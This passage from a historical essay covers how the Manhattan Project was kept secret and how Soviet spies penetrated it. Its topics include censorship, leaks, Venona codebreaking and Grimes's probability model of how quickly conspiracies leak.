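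Other parts of the project were not remote. Abe Krash, who edited the student newspaper at the University of Chicago, got into trouble in 1945 for printing a profile of Arthur Compton, the head of the project there. Krash later told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that he had thought the complaint preposterous, because anyone who had lunch in the university dining hall could see Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, two of the world's most famous physicists.

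The FBI checked each worker's background, and everyone signed a pledge of silence. At Los Alamos, censors read all the mail going in and out. Security officers there questioned the physicist Richard Feynman about the coded puzzles he liked to send his wife and asked him to stop. Billboards told workers not to repeat elsewhere what they had seen and heard.

The project's official history attributed employees' discretion mostly to patriotism and loyalty to the troops. Officials usually reprimanded indiscreet employees and reminded them of the Espionage Act. Patriotism is a believable motive during a world war, but the history was the security system's account of its own work.

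### The money and the press

Congressional leaders agreed to secret budget procedures with no legislative oversight, the museum reports. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists "black" budgets and minimal notification of Congress among the practices that the project pioneered or refined for later secret programmes. The size of the war made the money easier to hide. Monthly accounts that Groves's biographer, Robert Norris, posted under Wellerstein's article on the workforce add up to about $1.7 billion by the end of July 1945, well under 1 percent of the roughly $300 billion the United States spent on the war.

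Newspapers were harder to control, because American press censorship was voluntary. The Office of Censorship sent editors lists of subjects to avoid and rebuked those who ignored them, but it could not fine anyone. The office learned about the atomic programme only on 30 March 1943, according to the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017). Within days the British Ministry of Information let slip that saboteurs had blown up a plant in Norway that made heavy water, a substance useful in some nuclear reactors. The *New York Times* reported that heavy water might help release devastating power from the atom.

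On 28 June Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, sent a confidential note to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country. He asked them not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy or any of a list of elements that included uranium. The request was risky because it revealed to thousands of editors that the government was nervous about atomic energy.

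At Hanford, the officer in charge, Colonel Franklin Matthias, made a bargain with the newspapers instead. If they did not report on the site, he would make sure they got the story when it broke. The bargain held, perhaps because he was asking them only to wait.

### What 1,500 investigations found

The official history records more than 1,500 investigations of "loose talk" or leaked information from September 1943 on, and more than 1,200 violations of the rules on classified material that led to corrective action. Counterintelligence agents also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage.

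The museum describes these 1,500 investigations as 1,500 leaked secrets, which overstates the damage. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the terrible energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235 and contrasted it with the greater power of God. Agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF: A Secrecy Sieve* describes some cases that began with project staff. A young secretary at Oak Ridge wrote to her uncle that the war would soon be over once "the product" was finished, then left the letter on a bus and lost her job. A contractor in New York left a classified file at a train station.

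Most of the disclosures seem to have been accidental. The total reflects how hard investigators looked as well as how much people talked. Investigators followed up even sermons, so they would have opened many files even if every insider had been careful.

### The columnist who found Los Alamos

The worst newspaper leak, in Wellerstein's judgement, was "Forbidden City", which the *Cleveland Press* printed on 13 March 1944. John Raper, a columnist on holiday, named Los Alamos, guessed its population at 5,000 to 6,000, and identified Oppenheimer as its "Mr. Big". He described the armed guards and passed on rumours that there were tremendous explosions and that no mechanic there was allowed to finish a piece of work himself. A spy already thinking about atomic weapons would have found these details, taken together, worth following up.

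But Raper did not know what the laboratory was for. He suggested poison gas, new explosives, and a beam that would stop the engines of German planes, and he found the beam the most interesting. Major Peer de Silva, the head of security at Los Alamos, thought that Raper had combined local gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*, and that nobody could have prevented it. If so, the article was closer to outside discovery than to a leak, because Raper could have written it without being told anything by an insider.

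Groves stopped the story from spreading to other papers, and the Office of Censorship talked *Time* magazine out of a follow-up. Groves also considered drafting Raper and sending him to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

Lesser violations were common. Project staff had listed 77 by September 1944, and Wellerstein said in an interview carried by WQXR, a New York radio station, that a major newspaper broke the rules on atomic secrecy every couple of weeks. The president of the University of California, which nominally managed Los Alamos, did not know what the laboratory was making, but he said in a speech that it was working on a death ray that would end the war overnight.

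Groves may have worried most about a radio programme on atomic explosions. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* reprints a first-person account, apparently his, that describes this broadcast as the leak with the "worst potential for damage". The information came from a scientist outside the project, who seemed to have picked up hints from project scientists at a large laboratory in his city. His friend wrote the script, and a newsreader delivered it from a small station where apparently nobody had checked it against the censorship rules. This case is better evidence of how discreet insiders were than Raper's, because the hints probably came from them.

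### The story that described a bomb

Raper knew where the laboratory was but not what it made. That same month, March 1944, *Astounding Science-Fiction* published "Deadline", a short story about an atomic bomb by Cleve Cartmill, who did not know where the Americans were building one. Its hero, an agent of the "Seilla", sets out to destroy a bomb belonging to the "Sixa", and he explains at length how such a weapon would work. It would use uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that Oak Ridge was then separating from the common form.

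Most of the physics came from the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a letter to Cartmill in August 1943, he stated as fact that researchers had already separated uranium-235 in quantities "measured in pounds". Benford (1995), in *Old Legends*, points out that Cartmill's bomb would not have worked, but the story correctly identified separation as the key problem.

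An Army agent visited Campbell unannounced on 8 March. According to *The Astounding Investigation* (Berger, 1984), the project's security division had asked its Berkeley office to look into Cartmill by 10 March. Agents recorded the return addresses on his mail and got his postman to question him about the story. Cartmill claimed he had relied on general knowledge, but in May he showed an agent his letters from Campbell.

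The investigators found no leak, since the information was already public. Scientists had announced the discovery of fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, in 1939, and public discussion of chain reactions followed within months, according to Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data. An intelligence officer at Oak Ridge still objected that "Deadline" gathered the facts in one place and openly discussed steps the project was taking in secret.

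Accounts of what happened next differ. The New York Review of Science Fiction reports that Campbell received a stern letter and that his magazine ran no more atomic war stories for the next year. Scientifictionist (1946), a fan magazine, reported that Campbell persuaded the army not to suppress such stories by arguing that their sudden disappearance would tip off the enemy. No record of his reply is available to show which account is right.

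The censors later complained about a thriller, *The Last Secret*, that copied a passage on uranium-235 almost word for word from press reports. They learned of its paperback edition too late to stop it, but the head of the press division took comfort in thinking the book was "a load of poppycock". In April 1945, after a newspaper comic strip showed Superman standing in front of an atom smasher and walking away smiling, the censors asked that the strip stop mentioning atomic energy.

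Someone who read both Raper and Cartmill in March 1944, and connected them, would have had the most important parts of the secret. As far as anyone knows, no German or Japanese agent did. Wellerstein attributes this to weak Axis intelligence in America and a good deal of luck. False rumours also helped, because newspapers were reporting on freeze bombs and other fanciful weapons, which made a true story hard to pick out. The censors also made it less likely that anyone would confirm Raper's article by stopping other papers from following it up.

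### What the missing papers gave away

Campbell's supposed argument about sudden silence was a good one, because a Soviet physicist had already drawn the right conclusion from such a silence. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and a colleague had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. By 1942 Flerov was in uniform but still following the foreign journals, and he noticed that nobody was citing his discovery or publishing anything else on fission. He concluded that the Americans must be working on it in secret.

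Flerov wrote to his former superior, Igor Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov did not answer, Flerov wrote to Stalin, warning that once the West had a bomb, there would be no time to decide who was to blame for abandoning the Soviet work. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter.

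Moscow probably knew of the Western effort before Flerov's warning. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet intelligence had reported on British and American plans soon after the German invasion of June 1941. Stalin started a small programme around the end of 1942, after prodding from his scientists and spies, according to an archive's summary of a later letter from Kurchatov.

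Flerov's reasoning still exposes a weakness that insiders' loyalty could not have fixed. Physicists had stopped publishing on fission to deny information to the enemy, but their silence was informative to anyone who knew what papers to expect. To hide it, they would have had to keep publishing dull but plausible papers on the subject throughout the war.

### A secret with an end date

Using the bomb would reveal that it existed, so Groves and his superiors prepared the announcement beforehand. When the first test lit up the New Mexico desert in July 1945, the army told people nearby that an old ammunition dump had exploded. William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter, had written that cover story, according to The Conversation's *How American journalists covered the first use of the atomic bomb*. On 2 August the army warned the *Times*'s management that the bomb was coming, so that they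 could prepare.

Groves had also asked Henry Smyth to write an official account in advance, so the Smyth Report could come out within a week of Hiroshima. It described the laboratories, production sites and basic physics, and presumably showed the project's staff what they could now talk about.

A physicist who joined Los Alamos in 1943 had to hide the bomb's existence for only about two years. After that he could at least tell his family what he had been doing, which Bletchley's recruits were still forbidden to do.

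### The best-kept secret of the war?

On 9 August 1945 the *New York Times* reported that Byron Price, director of the Office of Censorship, considered the project the "best-kept single secret of the war", according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. Price was partly praising his own work, since his office had helped keep the secret. The public could not compare it with Ultra, which was still hidden.

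Price's claim is strongest for Germany, the main enemy from whom Groves wanted to hide the project. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. When the physicist Werner Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima, he suggested that some dilettante had bluffed the Americans. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, thinks most of the ten were genuinely surprised, but he is cautious about the transcripts because the scientists may have suspected the microphones, and Kurt Diebner, who ran a separate research group, said almost nothing.

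Scraps of information had reached Germany. A contact in Switzerland had told Heisenberg about a new American heavy-water plant, and in 1944 an official asked him about a rumour that the Americans were threatening to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, remarked at Farm Hall that British and American journals had printed nothing on uranium fission since January 1940. Three years earlier, Flerov had inferred from the lack of publications that the research had become secret.

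A February 1945 memo by J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, is better evidence than the transcripts because it records questions from Germans who did not know that Americans were listening. They had radioed the questions, which were about atomic research, to an agent whom the FBI secretly controlled. They asked where the Americans made heavy water and how they protected people from neutrons, but did not ask about separating uranium. They also seem not to have known that Hanford's reactors used carbon instead of heavy water. Such basic questions, three months before Germany surrendered, suggest that Berlin knew very little.

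Groves's security system deserves only part of the credit for keeping the project secret from Germany. The FBI had compromised German spy networks, and German scientists were so sure they were ahead that they had little reason to ask what the Americans were doing. Groves also used captured agents to mislead Berlin. Norris writes that in June 1944 Groves had them report a little atomic work at certain universities, which he thought would be more believable than reporting none. Wellerstein remarks that a better-coordinated enemy would have asked why Fermi was missing from the reports.

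There is too little evidence to judge how much Japan knew. A reader told Wellerstein about a Japanese documentary which apparently claims that the country's intelligence services noticed the odd behaviour of the 509th, the American air unit that dropped the bombs, but had concluded by 1945 that the United States was not enriching uranium. Wellerstein wanted to see the original sources. If the claim is right, Japan considered the possibility of an American bomb and wrongly ruled it out.

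Ordinary Americans, including most of the people who had worked on the bomb, did not know the secret. Among officials in Washington, however, it was something of an "open secret" that the army was working on a new super-weapon involving atomic energy, according to Wellerstein, quoted by History News Network. The rest of the country stayed ignorant partly because editors chose to cooperate, which a government cannot count on in peacetime.

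The project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union, although its own security officers did not realise it. The official history acknowledged attempts at espionage but maintained that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes the passage, from a page that the government had overlooked when it declassified the rest. The investigators had tracked down the source of a sermon in the South, but they did not suspect Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass or Ted Hall, who were all passing information to Moscow.

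## How did Soviet spies get into the Manhattan Project, and how long did they stay hidden?

In September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project, Soviet intelligence learned that Britain and the United States were discussing an atomic bomb. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history from the US Department of Energy, the news probably came from John Cairncross, who later passed on Ultra reports. Moscow then pressed its officers in America to find sources inside the project. Five of their sources worked at the project's American sites: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer at Los Alamos, and George Koval at Oak Ridge and in Dayton, Ohio.

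### Two physicists who volunteered

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party in 1930, more than a decade before he reached Los Alamos, and fled to England in 1933 after the Nazis came to power. In May 1941 the physicist Rudolf Peierls invited him to work on the British bomb project, and late that year Fuchs offered his services to Soviet intelligence. He came to New York in late 1943 with a delegation of British scientists, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014), and moved to the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos in August 1944. The Americans relied on Britain's clearance instead of vetting him themselves, so his past in the German party did not keep him out.

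Few people in the project had access as wide as Fuchs's. In New York, he developed the theory of the control system for a plant at Oak Ridge that enriched uranium. At Los Alamos, he worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to sustain an explosive chain reaction. In *Oscar Seborer* (2020), the laboratory's historian, Carr, considers him nearly unique among senior researchers because he knew both how to design the weapon and how to produce the material for it.

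Fuchs gave detailed information on the bomb's design to Harry Gold, a chemist who was a courier for Soviet officers. In April 1945 Moscow told its New York office that Fuchs's information was "of great value", according to NSA's *Venona Story* (2019). His colleagues at Los Alamos suspected nothing, and he went on supplying secrets intermittently after he returned to Britain in 1946. In *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) attributes his spying entirely to ideology. Fuchs said he had divided his mind into two compartments, one of which made friends while the other stood guard, and he called the result "a controlled schizophrenia".

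Hall had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. He probably passed vetting because at 18 he had so little past to investigate. In October 1944, the month he turned 19, he walked into the American Communist Party's office in New York. He was soon in touch with Sergey Kurnakov, who wrote on military affairs for a Soviet paper, and gave him a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of implosion. Hall's material was less detailed than Fuchs's, but it let Moscow check one against the other.

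In 1997 Hall said he had thought an American monopoly on nuclear weapons was dangerous. Wellerstein distrusts this explanation, which was easier to give in 1997 than in 1944, and suspects that ego played a large part. But Alexander Vassiliev, a journalist who was allowed to take notes in the KGB's archives, copied out a similar statement from the time, in which Hall argued that the Soviet Union had to keep up with the bomb's progress so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. Hall evidently did not make up the argument in old age, though ego may also have played a part.

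### Three soldiers from one detachment

Greenglass, Koval and Seborer all joined the project through the Special Engineer Detachment, an army unit that supplied it with technically trained soldiers. The army wanted people who could operate a lathe or wire a circuit, and all three were good at their jobs.

Greenglass was a machinist who had joined the Young Communist League in early 1943. He reached Los Alamos in August 1944, after a few weeks at Oak Ridge, and helped make moulds for the explosive charges that drove the implosion. In November his brother-in-law, the engineer Julius Rosenberg, recruited him and his wife, Ruth. Years afterwards Greenglass put his decision down to youth and stupidity, but added that he had been "a good Communist". In mid-1945 he sent Rosenberg a crude sketch of the bomb and twelve pages of notes.

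A background check could have found Greenglass's membership of the league. The army's Signal Corps did find that Rosenberg had belonged to the Communist Party, and dismissed him in early 1945. Apparently nobody asked where his brother-in-law was working, and Greenglass stayed at Los Alamos for another year.

Koval was the only trained intelligence agent among the five. He was born in Iowa to immigrants from Belarus, and his family moved to the Soviet Union in 1932, during the Depression. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, recruited and trained him and sent him back to America in 1939. In August 1944 the army posted him to Oak Ridge as a health physics officer with top-secret clearance, and he passed on information about the plants there. In June 1945 he moved to Dayton, where he obtained details of the polonium initiator that started the bomb's chain reaction. His American birth must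 have made him look like any other recruit, but a thorough check should have found his seven years in the Soviet Union.

Oscar Seborer, an electrical engineer from New York, arrived at Los Alamos on 21 December 1944 after a posting at Oak Ridge. He worked in a group that developed the circuit for setting off the bomb's detonators simultaneously, and he helped monitor the first test. Klehr and Haynes (2019) report in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* that every child in his family gravitated towards the Communist Party. Oscar's contact was Isidore Needleman, a college friend of his eldest brother and a lawyer for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. Oscar seemed more detached from the party than most of his siblings, which may be why the army accepted him.

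No one has established exactly what Seborer handed over. Needleman later claimed that it was "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but a 1947 KGB message describes the group around the Seborer brothers as hardly used. Klehr and Haynes suggest that the group had worked for the GRU before the KGB took it over in 1945, which would explain the contradiction. Carr judges that Seborer could have known about the firing circuit and some of the steps in assembling the bomb, but very little about its physics or how its fuel was produced.

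### Why wartime security missed them

Groves's security officers opened letters, listened to telephone calls and investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk, but they caught no spies at Los Alamos. These methods were good at catching careless people, but spies had more reason than anyone else to be careful about what they wrote and said.

The officers had some success elsewhere. In February 1943 they and the FBI learned that Soviet agents were trying to reach physicists at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. They put the physicists under surveillance and, where possible, had them drafted and assigned to less sensitive work. In 1944 the project dismissed several suspects from its Chicago laboratory and another from Berkeley.

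The FBI could more easily catch spies who dealt with people it was already watching. Its agents had been following Steve Nelson, a senior communist in Berkeley, for weeks when a KGB general visited him in April 1943. But Fuchs and Hall had volunteered to spy, and Greenglass and Seborer had contacts that looked like ordinary family connections. Fuchs, Greenglass and Hall were at Los Alamos at the same time, but none knew that the other two were spying, so a confession from one would not have directly exposed the others.

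The security system was also aimed mainly at Germany and Japan. After the war, Groves argued in congressional hearings that his officers had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty. Because the Soviet Union was an ally, it could post large numbers of officials in the United States, and the White House did not want to offend it. When America's wartime intelligence agency, the OSS, bought Soviet cipher documents from Finnish exiles in late 1944, the White House ordered the agency to return them to the Soviet embassy.

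Secrecy also hindered the investigators. According to *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a documentary history from the NSA and the CIA, FBI director Hoover allegedly did not know about the Manhattan Project until Nelson inadvertently revealed it to him in the spring of 1943. That August, the FBI received an anonymous letter naming eleven KGB officers in North America. It decided that the letter was largely accurate but apparently did not share it with other agencies until after the war.

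Stricter vetting would have excluded people the project badly needed. Many physicists had belonged to the Communist Party before the war, and OSTI doubts that any security system could have kept every spy out. Even junior men were in demand. In May 1945 two groups at Los Alamos wanted Seborer, and the physicist directing the first bomb test wrote that Seborer would be "extremely valuable" to one of them.

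### How much the spies helped Moscow

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Its design was nearly identical to that of the bomb the Americans had tested in New Mexico four years earlier, so the spies clearly influenced what the Soviets built. Historians disagree about whether the spies also helped them build it much sooner.

OSTI estimates that espionage probably saved the Soviet programme at least 12 to 18 months. David Holloway thought in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies a saving of roughly two to three years. Michael Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* that Soviet scientists checked the stolen material so laboriously that it may not have saved them any time, though it surely reduced their uncertainty.

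Wellerstein also thinks the saving is hard to measure, because the Soviets redid all the work independently. He adds that most of the effort in making a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium, and the Soviets had to work out most of that themselves. If plutonium production determined how soon they could build a bomb, getting the design early helped them less than the similarity of the two bombs suggests.

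Spying probably still saved the Soviets some time, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. Having two sources describe the same device also made it less likely that the Americans had planted false plans. But the estimates are informed judgements about how long a Soviet programme without spies would have taken, which nobody can observe, so the number of months is only a rough guide.

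Historians agree more on which spy mattered most. In 2020 the *New York Times* claimed that Seborer had probably known more than the other three Los Alamos spies and had played a crucial role in the Soviet bomb. Carr rejects this and considers Seborer's information about as valuable as Greenglass's. He argues that Fuchs did by far the most damage. Yuli Khariton, one of the most senior Soviet bomb scientists, later wrote that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs, and suggested giving him a medal.

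### How Venona exposed them

The security officers had failed to catch the spies through their letters, but American codebreakers identified some of them from Soviet telegrams. The army had been collecting these coded telegrams since 1939 but could not read them. On 1 February 1943 it set up a small group to study them, partly because the head of its special intelligence branch feared that Stalin might make a separate peace with Hitler. The work, later called Venona, continued until 1980.

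The Soviets used one-time pads, as Bletchley did for its reports to commanders. A clerk looked up each word or phrase in a codebook, which gave a four-digit number. He then added random digits, known as the key, from a page of the pad, without carrying tens. But in early 1942, when the war was going badly, the KGB's cipher centre broke the rule against reusing keys, for unknown reasons. It printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages and bound them into different pads.

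The duplication let codebreakers cancel out the random digits. Suppose one message contains the code number 3481 and another contains 1520, and the clerks add the same key, 7295, to both, digit by digit and without carrying. The telegrams will show 0676 and 8715. Subtracting the second from the first in the same way, without borrowing, gives 2961, which is also the difference between 3481 and 1520. The codebreakers then know how two entries in the codebook are related, even though they don't know the key. With enough such pairs, and a great deal of guesswork about what Soviet officials were likely to write, they could start to recover the code.

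The linguist Meredith Gardner began reconstructing the KGB's codebook in 1946. On 20 December he read a 1944 message that listed the leading scientists on the Manhattan Project. The codebreakers eventually read 49 percent of the 1944 messages from the KGB's New York office to Moscow, but only 15 percent of those from 1943 and 1.8 percent of those from 1942. Hall and Greenglass both started spying in 1944, the year whose cables were easiest to read.

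Even when investigators could read a message, they had to work out whom it described, because the KGB used cover names for its agents. The FBI identified "Charles" and "Rest" as Fuchs in the summer of 1949, helped by a message that quoted a paper he had written. British investigators questioned him later that year, and he confessed in January 1950. His information led the FBI to Gold, and Gold led it to Greenglass, who confessed in June and implicated Julius Rosenberg. The chain ended with Julius and his wife, Ethel, who refused to name anyone and were executed in 1953.

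Hall was easier to identify, because one cable about his recruitment gave his real name. He was much harder to convict.

### Why the evidence stayed out of court

Using a decrypted cable in a trial would have meant publicly admitting that the Americans could read Soviet messages. The government faced this problem in 1949, when it tried Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst and the first person arrested because of Venona. FBI witnesses were not allowed to mention the cables. Robert Lamphere, the agent who worked with Gardner, testified instead that the FBI had suspected her because of a reliable "confidential informant".

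Prosecutors therefore needed a confession or a witness, and in Hall's case they had neither. Gold could not testify against him because Hall had used a different courier, Lona Cohen, who had vanished with her husband from their New York apartment in June 1950. When the FBI questioned Hall in 1951, he admitted nothing. His spying seemed to be over, and the government dropped the matter.

The FBI knew that Hall was a spy but the public did not, and the bureau's silence about Venona helped protect him for more than forty years.

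### How Moscow learned about Venona

Moscow knew about the codebreaking long before most of the American government did. William Weisband, a Soviet agent since the 1930s, joined the codebreakers' Russian section in 1945. By 1947 he could have reported that the codebreakers were reading KGB messages. Kim Philby arrived in Washington in autumn 1949 as a British liaison officer and regularly received copies of the translations. By late September he had learned that investigators believed "Charles" was Fuchs. In October Moscow reportedly began advising American agents who had dealt with Fuchs.

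This knowledge was of limited use to Moscow. The Soviets had used most of the duplicated pages by the time they discovered the mistake, and they could not take back telegrams the Americans already had. They could only warn agents and wait to see which ones the codebreakers would identify.

Venona remained secret from people in Washington who had good reason to know about it. The CIA got its first official briefing in 1953, according to the NSA's history, more than three years after Philby started reading the translations. Benson and Warner found no definitive evidence that President Truman was ever told, and he continued to insist that wartime espionage had been insignificant.

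The public's one small clue came in 1948, when the press reported that Elizabeth Bentley, a former Soviet courier, had told a grand jury that a White House aide had warned the Soviets their code was about to be broken. Lamphere described his investigations in a 1986 memoir, but the government did not begin releasing the translations until July 1995. It started with 49 messages about atomic espionage and eventually published about 3,000.

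Secrecy still had some value after Philby left Washington in 1951. The codebreakers made another breakthrough in 1953 and 1954, which opened up older messages, and investigators kept trying to identify agents for decades. Moscow knew that the Americans had broken its cipher, but not necessarily which messages they could now read. The reason for secrecy was much weaker by 1980, when the work stopped, but the project stayed secret from the public for another fifteen years.

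### How long each spy stayed hidden

Fuchs began passing British atomic secrets in 1941. His secret is usually said to have lasted about five years, but that counts only from his time at Los Alamos.

| Spy | Began spying on the bomb | Investigators identified him | Public learned | Time hidden from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Late 1941; at Los Alamos from August 1944 | 1949 | Early 1950 | About 8 years, or 5½ from his arrival at Los Alamos |
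| Greenglass | November 1944 | 1950 | 1950 | About 5½ years |
| Hall | Autumn 1944 | 1949–50 | 1995 | Just over 50 years |
| Koval | 1944 | Uncertain | 2007 | About 63 years |
| Seborer | 1945 or earlier | 1955 | 2019 | About 74 years |

None of the five was exposed by his own public confession. Koval left America in 1948 and died in Moscow in 2006. His secret came out in November 2007, when Vladimir Putin made him a Hero of the Russian Federation.

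The FBI learned Seborer's secret because his accomplice Needleman talked. Seborer had left for Europe in July 1951 with his brother Stuart, Stuart's wife and her mother, and all four disappeared behind the Iron Curtain. Needleman, worried that he had heard nothing from them, asked Jack Childs, a fellow communist, to enquire through party contacts in Canada. In 1955 he told Childs that Oscar had been in New Mexico, wrote down what Oscar had handed over, then burned the paper. Childs was an FBI informant, and the bureau had also bugged Needleman's office.

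The FBI then had its own reason to keep quiet. Jack Childs and his brother Morris were reporting from inside the leadership of the American Communist Party, and if the bureau had asked openly about the Seborers, Needleman would have suspected Jack. The brothers worked for the FBI until 1980. Klehr and Haynes published the story of Oscar's spying in 2019, drawing on a few dozen pages scattered among tens of thousands that the bureau had released in 2011.

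Russian intelligence may have tried to protect Hall as well. In the early 1990s, KGB officers' memoirs described a Los Alamos spy called "Perseus" whose life did not match Hall's. Klehr and Haynes believe Perseus was invented to shield Hall, who was still alive and had not been publicly exposed.

The table covers only spies who have been publicly named. OSTI lists several others who have never been positively identified, including "Quantum", who in 1943 supplied information on enriching uranium, and "Mar", a physicist who moved to Hanford that October. In the summer of 1944, a stranger left a package of secret project documents at the Soviet consulate in New York and hurried away. Soviet intelligence wanted to recruit him but never found out who he was.

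## How does the chance of a leak grow with the number of insiders?

The Soviet sources inside the Manhattan Project were a handful of people among perhaps a few thousand insiders. A simple probability model gives an estimate of how much greater the risk of a leak would have been if twice as many people had known the secret. Grimes's 2016 paper on conspiracies uses a variation of this model.

### The basic model

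Suppose that each of $N$ insiders has the same leak rate $p$, and that no insider's behaviour affects anyone else's. One insider then gets through a year without leaking with probability $1-p$. Independent probabilities multiply, so the chance that all $N$ insiders stay silent for $t$ years is $(1-p)^{Nt}$. When $p$ is small, this is almost exactly

$$S(t) = e^{-pNt}$$

where $S$ is the survival probability and $e$ is about 2.718. The exponent is the leak rate multiplied by the number of person-years. The hazard is $pN$ per year and stays the same however old the secret is.

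If each of $N$ insiders leaks a secret at a constant rate of $p$ per year, the secret lasts $1/(pN)$ years on average, so doubling the number of insiders halves its average life. At a leak rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, a secret with 100 insiders lasts 100 years on average, and one with 200 lasts 50.

The chance of exposure by a given date grows more slowly than the number of insiders, because it cannot go above 100 percent. At the same leak rate per insider, going from 100 to 200 insiders nearly doubles the ten-year risk, from 9.5 to 18 percent. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it only from 63 to 86 percent.

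The model still works when insiders have different leak rates, because the hazard is the sum of those rates. If 99 careful people each have a leak rate of 1 in 100,000 and one talkative person has a rate of 1 in 100, the talkative person accounts for 91 percent of the hazard. Dismissing half of the careful people would reduce the hazard by less than 5 percent.

Some leaks go unnoticed, as Bertrand's book on Enigma did, so the leak rate $p$ must count only those that attract attention. If only one leak in five does, $p$ is a fifth of the rate at which insiders talk, and the secret lasts five times as long.

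### Grimes's formula and his three cases

Grimes wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the Moon landings, by asking how long so many people could have kept quiet. For a constant number of insiders, Grimes gives the chance $L$ that the secret has leaked after $t$ years as

$$L = 1 - e^{-t\,[1-(1-p)^N]}$$

This model replaces $pN$ in the basic model with $1-(1-p)^N$, the chance that at least one of the $N$ insiders leaks within a year. The two expressions are almost equal for small groups.

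To estimate $p$, he took three scandals and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time each came out. For a given number of insiders and years, that assumption sets a minimum leak rate.

Besides PRISM, Grimes used the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld penicillin after it was known to cure the disease. He dated the secret from 1947 to 1972, when Peter Buxtun exposed it, and took the size of the service's present-day officer corps as the number of insiders. His last case was the FBI's forensic laboratory, where Frederic Whitehurst spent years writing to his superiors about unreliable tests before he exposed them in 1998. Grimes counted the laboratory's modern staff and dated the secret from 1992, when Whitehurst began writing.

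| Case | Insiders | Years | Person-years | Leak rate per insider per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (all NSA staff) | 30,000 | 6 | 180,000 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 167,500 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 2.45 in ten thousand |

Grimes gives every case the same 50 percent chance, so each leak rate is roughly 0.69 divided by the person-years, which he does not list. The rates for PRISM and Tuskegee are close because PRISM's large staff over a short time happens to give about the same total as Tuskegee's smaller staff over a long time. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that 4 in a million is a typical rate, quite apart from the doubts about using only secrets that came out.

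Grimes used the lowest of the three rates, 4.09 in a million. Even so, if all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak in 1965 had known that the Moon landings were fake, the chance of exposure would have reached 95 percent after 3.68 years. He also calculated that at most 1,257 people could share a secret for 10 years without the risk going above 5 percent. The limit falls to 251 people for 50 years and 125 for 100 years.

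All of these limits amount to about 12,500 person-years, which can mean many people keeping the secret for a short time or a few people keeping it for a long time. At the FBI laboratory's leak rate, the limit is about 210 person-years, or 21 people for ten years.

Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable, but this holds only if a 5 percent risk of exposure is unacceptable. At his preferred leak rate, his formula gives 1,000 insiders a 4 percent risk of exposure over ten years and an even chance of keeping their secret for about 170 years.

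The same rate also makes Ultra's long secrecy look less surprising. If Ultra had 10,000 insiders from 1945 to 1974, and none of them died, they accumulated 290,000 person-years and had about a 30 percent chance of no leak. At the FBI laboratory's rate, they would have had practically no chance.

### Why unlimited insiders would still need three years

Grimes's formula goes wrong for very large groups because it uses a probability where it should use a rate. At his leak rate, 411,000 insiders would produce an expected 1.68 leaks a year, so the chance of at least one leak within a year is 81 percent. Grimes puts 0.81 into the exponent as if it were the expected number of leaks, and his formula then gives a first-year risk of only 56 percent, which contradicts the 81 percent he started from.

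Grimes's yearly hazard can't exceed 1, however many people know the secret, because it is a probability. At a hazard of 1, the chance of exposure after $t$ years is $1-e^{-t}$, which reaches 95 percent after 3.00 years (the natural logarithm of 20). By this formula, a secret known to everyone on Earth would probably last for months and might last for years.

| Insiders | Years to a 95% chance of exposure, Grimes | Same, basic model |
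|---|---|---|
| 22,000 (two public health bodies) | 34.78 | 33.3 |
| 29,083 (climate scientists) | 26.77 | 25.2 |
| 411,000 (NASA in 1965) | 3.68 | 1.78 |
| 714,000 (eight drug companies) | 3.17 | 1.03 |
| Unlimited | 3.00 | 0 |

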